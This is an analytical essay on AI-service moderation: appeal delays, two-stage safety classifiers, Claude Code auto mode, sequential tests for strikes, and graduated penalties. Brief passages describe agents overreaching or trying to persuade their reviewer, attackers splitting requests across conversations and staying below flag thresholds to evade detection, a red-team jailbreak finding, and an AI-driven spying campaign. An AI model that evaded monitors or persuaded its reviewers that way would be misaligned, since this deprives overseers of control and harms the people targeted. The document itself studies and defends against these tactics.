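Platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. Many of these may be justified, since spammers can flood appeal systems too. But reviewers are also guessing when they reject a complaint, so counting rejections against a user can penalize that user again for reviewers' repeated mistakes. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process.

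### Losses that restoration cannot repair

An appeal can reach the correct decision too late to shorten the penalty. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI apologised to a security researcher and restored their account 11 days after banning it for "Cyber Abuse". OpenAI reportedly told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering, the activity behind the ban. Eleven days is fast for an appeal, but too slow to shorten OpenAI's seven-day API suspension.

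A freelancer who earns €100 a day through an account would lose €6,500 during a 65-day wait, and restoring the account would not return that money. Appeals Centre Europe also mentions lost contact with friends and lost memories. For users of AI services, 机器之心 points to saved prompts, half-finished projects and client work.

Letting users retrieve their data can limit some of these losses even if the ban stays. OpenAI's support staff told rvarella, who had years of work in the account, to request a copy of the data through the company's privacy portal. A copy lets the user move to another service without first winning the appeal, though it doesn't immediately restore a working project.

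Platforms need to fix payments and stored penalties separately from restoring an account or post. OpenAI was still sorting out subscriptions and credits after it had restored the wrongly suspended accounts. The DSA lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but a platform can make an honest mistake without breaching them. A reversal should also remove any strike, because otherwise the mistake can count towards the next ban. In a Romanian case, Appeals Centre Europe found that a post had not broken TikTok's rule on hate speech and recommended restoring the post and deleting the strike. TikTok later confirmed that it had done so.

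## Designs that limit the damage of a wrong flag

An appeal begins only after a penalty has started to do harm, but operators can prevent much of that harm by changing what happens between the flag and the penalty.

### Escalating before penalizing

A flag can trigger a second check instead of a penalty. Constitutional Classifiers++, the Anthropic system behind the 0.05% rate in the earlier examples, does this when it screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a tiny classifier that uses numbers the chatbot already computes while it writes, so it adds little computation and can check every exchange. If the probe's score reaches a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluates the request and the answer together. A weighted average of the two scores determines whether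 the system refuses.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing every escalated exchange would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms add only a little computing time. Anthropic reports that the full system adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

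That first generation refused 0.38% of traffic, but escalation explains little of the improvement. The researchers also rebuilt the older design and tested two intermediate ones:

| System | Traffic refused | Computing cost (rebuilt older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for request and answer | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
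| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | 28 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The rebuilt older design had already achieved about nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, and the single classifier that read everything refused slightly less than the final system. Escalation mainly makes a careful check affordable. A service that can't afford to run its best classifier on every message can still run it on the messages that might lead to a penalty.

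The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Testers found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At the rebuilt older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions covered only weapons. Expert testers outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage version that lacked the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

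Google uses a similar reject option, but with a language model instead of a person reviewing the uncertain cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe for requests about hacking with two thresholds. The system clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Only about 8% of requests went to the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. It did little against attackers who adapt.

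Under Google's rule, a harmless request that the probe scores very high gets no second check. Anthropic's rule always adds one, but the final score averages the logits, with 55% of the weight on the probe. If the probe puts the chance of harm at 99.8% and the second classifier puts it at 1.8%, the combined score is still 82%. An operator who wants to protect people from confident mistakes should let the second stage overrule the first completely, at least before imposing a lasting penalty.

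A second check that reviews only flagged cases cannot reduce misses, and it usually adds some by clearing flags that were correct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this tradeoff. Auto mode decides whether a coding agent may run a command without asking the user. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and if it flags a command, the same model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides.

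| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An outside test was much less favourable. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich gave the agent tasks that varied in how clearly the user had specified them. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, where instructions are usually clearer, but they suggest that rereading the same text helps little when the text doesn't make clear what the user meant.

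Auto mode also has a sensible alternative to strikes. After a block, the agent is given the reason and tries a safer approach, so a false positive usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user instead of imposing a heavier automatic penalty.

### Weighing flags instead of counting them

A strike rule counts flagged messages and ignores unflagged ones. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a better way to combine evidence that arrives piece by piece. The test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the results so far, flagged or not.

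Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an offender, and that the classifier flags 60% of an offender's messages and 1% of a harmless user's. A flag is then 60 times as likely to come from an offender. An unflagged message is 40/99, or about 0.404, times as likely. If the errors are independent,

odds of harm = (1 / 9,999) × 60^(flagged messages) × 0.404^(unflagged messages)

One flag raises the probability to 0.6% (odds of 60 to 9,999). The table shows how quickly further flags raise it and unflagged messages lower it.

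| Flags | No unflagged messages | 3 unflagged | 10 unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 2.3% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99% | 13% |

A three-strike rule would treat every case in the third row the same, although the probability ranges from 96% to 0.25%. Each flag cancels out about four and a half unflagged messages.

Wald's test needs two limits for the product of the ratios, leaving out the starting odds. If α is the share of harmless users the operator is willing to penalize and β the share of offenders it is willing to clear, then the test

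- penalizes when the product reaches (1 − β) / α
- clears the user when it falls to β / (1 − α)
- waits for another message otherwise.

In the earlier cost example, closing an account required a 75% chance of harm, or odds of 3 to 1. At this base rate, the product has to reach about 30,000 to give those odds. Two flags in a row bring it to 3,600, so the test continues, and a third brings it to 216,000, which is enough to close the account. With β at 10%, a limit of 30,000 corresponds to an α of 0.003%. In a million users, the test would therefore penalize about 90 of the 100 offenders and at most about 30 harmless people, a precision of at least about 75%.

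Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109 to check whether an AI agent still passes 90% of its tests or has slipped to 80%. Wald's needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has slipped. In enforcement, a faster test would stop offenders sooner and leave harmless users under suspicion for less time.

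The example's figures depend on assumptions that often fail, such as that every message an offender sends is harmful. If only one in ten is harmful, and the rest are flagged at the same rate as other users' messages, the classifier flags 6.9% of the offender's messages. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the user is an offender by 6.9 instead of 60, and three flags in a row imply a 3% chance instead of 96%.

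Attackers can also avoid being flagged by asking for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and assembling them later. The detector in *Magnet* (2026) keeps a list of the parts each user has collected towards a known type of attack. Anthropic has begun to offer a service with a similar aim to business customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. The service looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). Both approaches need a long record of what each user has asked, which reduces privacy for users who aren't attackers.

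An operator also has to decide what happens after the test clears someone, which in the example takes three unflagged messages in a row. If a new test then starts, a harmless user who sends 2,000 messages a year goes through about 650 tests, and the upper limit on their chance of a wrongful penalty rises from 0.003% per test to about 2% per year. The operator could instead run one test forever and never clear anybody, which keeps the limit at about 0.003% for life. But attackers could then protect themselves by sending harmless messages first, because after 100 unflagged messages it would take 25 flags in a row to trigger the penalty.

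False flags do the most damage when they cluster. Suppose a harmless user's project name triggers a first false flag and gives each later message a 50% chance of being flagged too. If an offender's messages are still flagged 60% of the time, the second and third flags each multiply the odds of harm by only 1.2. Three flags then imply a 0.9% chance of harm. An operator who assumed the flags were independent would calculate a 96% chance and close the account.

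*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines chats from a public site where people compare models and finds that 37.4% of flagged messages exactly repeat an earlier flagged one. Many of these repeats come from people pasting the same template to get around a model's rules, so they aren't all false positives. Exact repeats are easy to find, so an operator can count each distinct text once.

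Messages that are merely similar are harder to handle. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a test for spotting AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. It compares whole sequences of scores instead of multiplying separate ones, so it can account for false flags that come in runs. To train such a test on accounts, an operator would need many complete histories from people it knows to be harmless and from people it knows to be harmful, and histories of harmful people are scarce. An easier precaution is to require that at least one piece of evidence come from a different source, such as a login record or a reviewer who reads the messages.

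### Matching the penalty to the certainty

If a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, an operator can choose a penalty to fit them. The next table combines the figures from Wald's test with the invented costs used earlier to set thresholds.

| Flags in a row, independent | Chance of harm | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | A second check on that message | The second check |
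| 2 | 26% | A one-day hold on the riskiest feature | The end of the day |
| 3 | 96% | A suspension, and human review before closure | The review, or a fixed date |

After one flag, even a refusal is justified only if a miss would do at least about 165 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is easily true for weapons but not for rude language. After two flags, a one-day hold prevents up to 26 units of harm and does an expected 18.5 units to harmless users, whereas closing the account would do them 222.

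A temporary hold should expire automatically on a fixed date. If it lasts until a person reviews the case, a backlog prolongs it, and a bug like Discord's may make it permanent. A fixed date shifts the burden of slow reviews from the user to the operator, which loses the hold if it doesn't review the case in time. However, attackers can flood the review queue and wait for their own holds to expire, so an operator may need the power to extend holds in the most serious cases. It should then count how often it does so.

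The least intrusive hold covers only part of an answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that updates its score with every word fragment the model reads or writes. A harmful request raises the score, but if the model then declines or offers something safe, the score is meant to fall so that the answer can continue. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless test conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Wrongly flagging 5% may be acceptable when the hold ends within the same answer, but it would be far too high a rate for a lasting penalty, even considering that the harmless conversations were deliberately difficult.

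Penalties can also increase with repeated violations and ease as violations become less frequent. The Oversight Board asked Meta for more of these intermediate penalties. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations. This penalty is mild and fairly narrow because the user keeps the account and most of its functions.

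It could still trap people, because a more sensitive filter produces more false flags. Suppose a harmless user sends 160 messages a month, and the stricter filter raises the share of their messages flagged by mistake from 0.5% to 2%. If release requires a month with at most one flag, their chance of release each month falls from 81% to 17%. Anthropic doesn't say which flags count. An operator can avoid the problem by blocking at the stricter threshold but counting only the messages that the ordinary threshold would also have flagged.

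A narrow penalty is also useful when the operator doesn't know who is to blame. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tries to distinguish advertisers who break the rules from those whose accounts have been hijacked. Rule-breakers get a penalty, while hijacking victims get help recovering their accounts. Confusing the two was the most common error for every method tested. Pausing the adverts is right in both cases, so an operator can do that first and decide later whether to penalize the owner.

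Deleting a suspended user's data should be a separate decision from the suspension, with a later date. EU users have six months to complain about a suspension, but if the platform deletes their files after 30 days, a user who wins in the fourth month gets back an empty account. Keeping the files takes storage and risks a leak, and some material is illegal to keep. An operator can limit these problems by locking the files and letting the user download what is lawful.

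Human review before every permanent ban is the most expensive of these measures. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 11.4 million bans that Anthropic imposed in the first half of 2026 would take about 1,300 people working eight-hour days. Most of that work would be wasted if many of the accounts were made in bulk an hour earlier. An owner who loses an hour-old account loses very little, and if a wrongful closure does 5 units of harm, the threshold for closing the account is about 5%. If 2% of the bans hit accounts with a real history, 26 reviewers could check those. Skipping review for new accounts works only if an innocent newcomer can open another account, and they can't if the ban also covers their phone number.

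Software can help order the queue. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude's safety assessments of its own conversations flag 78% of those that a stronger classifier rates as potentially harmful and 94% of high-priority conversations, so most of the conversations they miss are less urgent. The assessments have also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. Each assessment includes a one-sentence reason, which reviewers should probably see only after they have formed their own view.

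### The case for immediate hard enforcement

Some harm happens faster than any review. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 spying campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work itself. A reviewer who opened such a case the next morning would be too late to stop the break-in.

Suppose a service refuses a flagged request for help with a weapon but leaves the account open during a one-day review. An offender who makes 100 more attempts that day, each with a 0.1% chance of getting through, succeeds about 9.5% of the time. If a success does a million units of harm and suspending a harmless user for a day does 25, suspension is justified when the probability that the user is an offender is above 0.03%. After a single flag that probability is 0.6%, so the fixed rule is better than the cautious design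 in this case.

Delay also helps adversaries who plan around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes groups that continually test the company's safeguards. Such a group can learn how many flags lead to a hold, stay just below that number, and act before a review takes place. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse cases in the report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. This is only weak evidence that strict safeguards work, because Fable came out only in June and Anthropic chose which cases to include.

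Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

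The difference is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. It is a strong argument against asking a tired person to judge hundreds of routine cases, but weaker evidence about reviewing rare and serious ones. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Reviewers of permanent bans would probably also do better with a few substantial cases a day than with many small ones.

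An agent may also persuade its reviewer to approve something it shouldn't, so Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the auto mode check. Anthropic also found that including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the check worse. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", mainly sending private code or passwords outside, that the check should never approve. Users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the rule doesn't stop someone with a harmless purpose.

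These arguments are convincing when serious harm could occur before a review ends and the penalty would prevent it. The operator should then block at once, and may suspend at a far lower probability than usual. The gradual approach is better when the harm is reversible, when checks on each request already stop most of it, or when an offender can open another account. The case for immediate enforcement is also stronger when waiting would bring no new evidence, for example because the operator keeps no record of the conversation. Even then, the penalty needs an end date, because the operator will never have better grounds for a permanent ban than it has now.

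The amount of harm that immediate blocks prevent is mostly unknown, because nobody sees what would have happened if a blocked request had been answered. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an accidental exception, in which Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with paid contractors over 11 months. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifiers would have refused about 66,500 of those exchanges, probably almost all of them harmless. But the company knows its contractors, and they have little reason to attack it, so the result can't be applied to the public.

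There is also little evidence of how the gentler designs affect users. The month-long trial of Constitutional Classifiers++ counted refusals that users never saw, so it couldn't show how people react to them. Anthropic gives no figures for how many users are under its stricter filters, how long they stay there or how many reoffend after the filters are lifted. The published examples of Wald's test concern AI agents under evaluation, not customers' accounts. A service could fill part of this gap by randomly exempting some users from lasting restrictions, as described earlier, and comparing how many restricted and exempt users break the rules over the following months.
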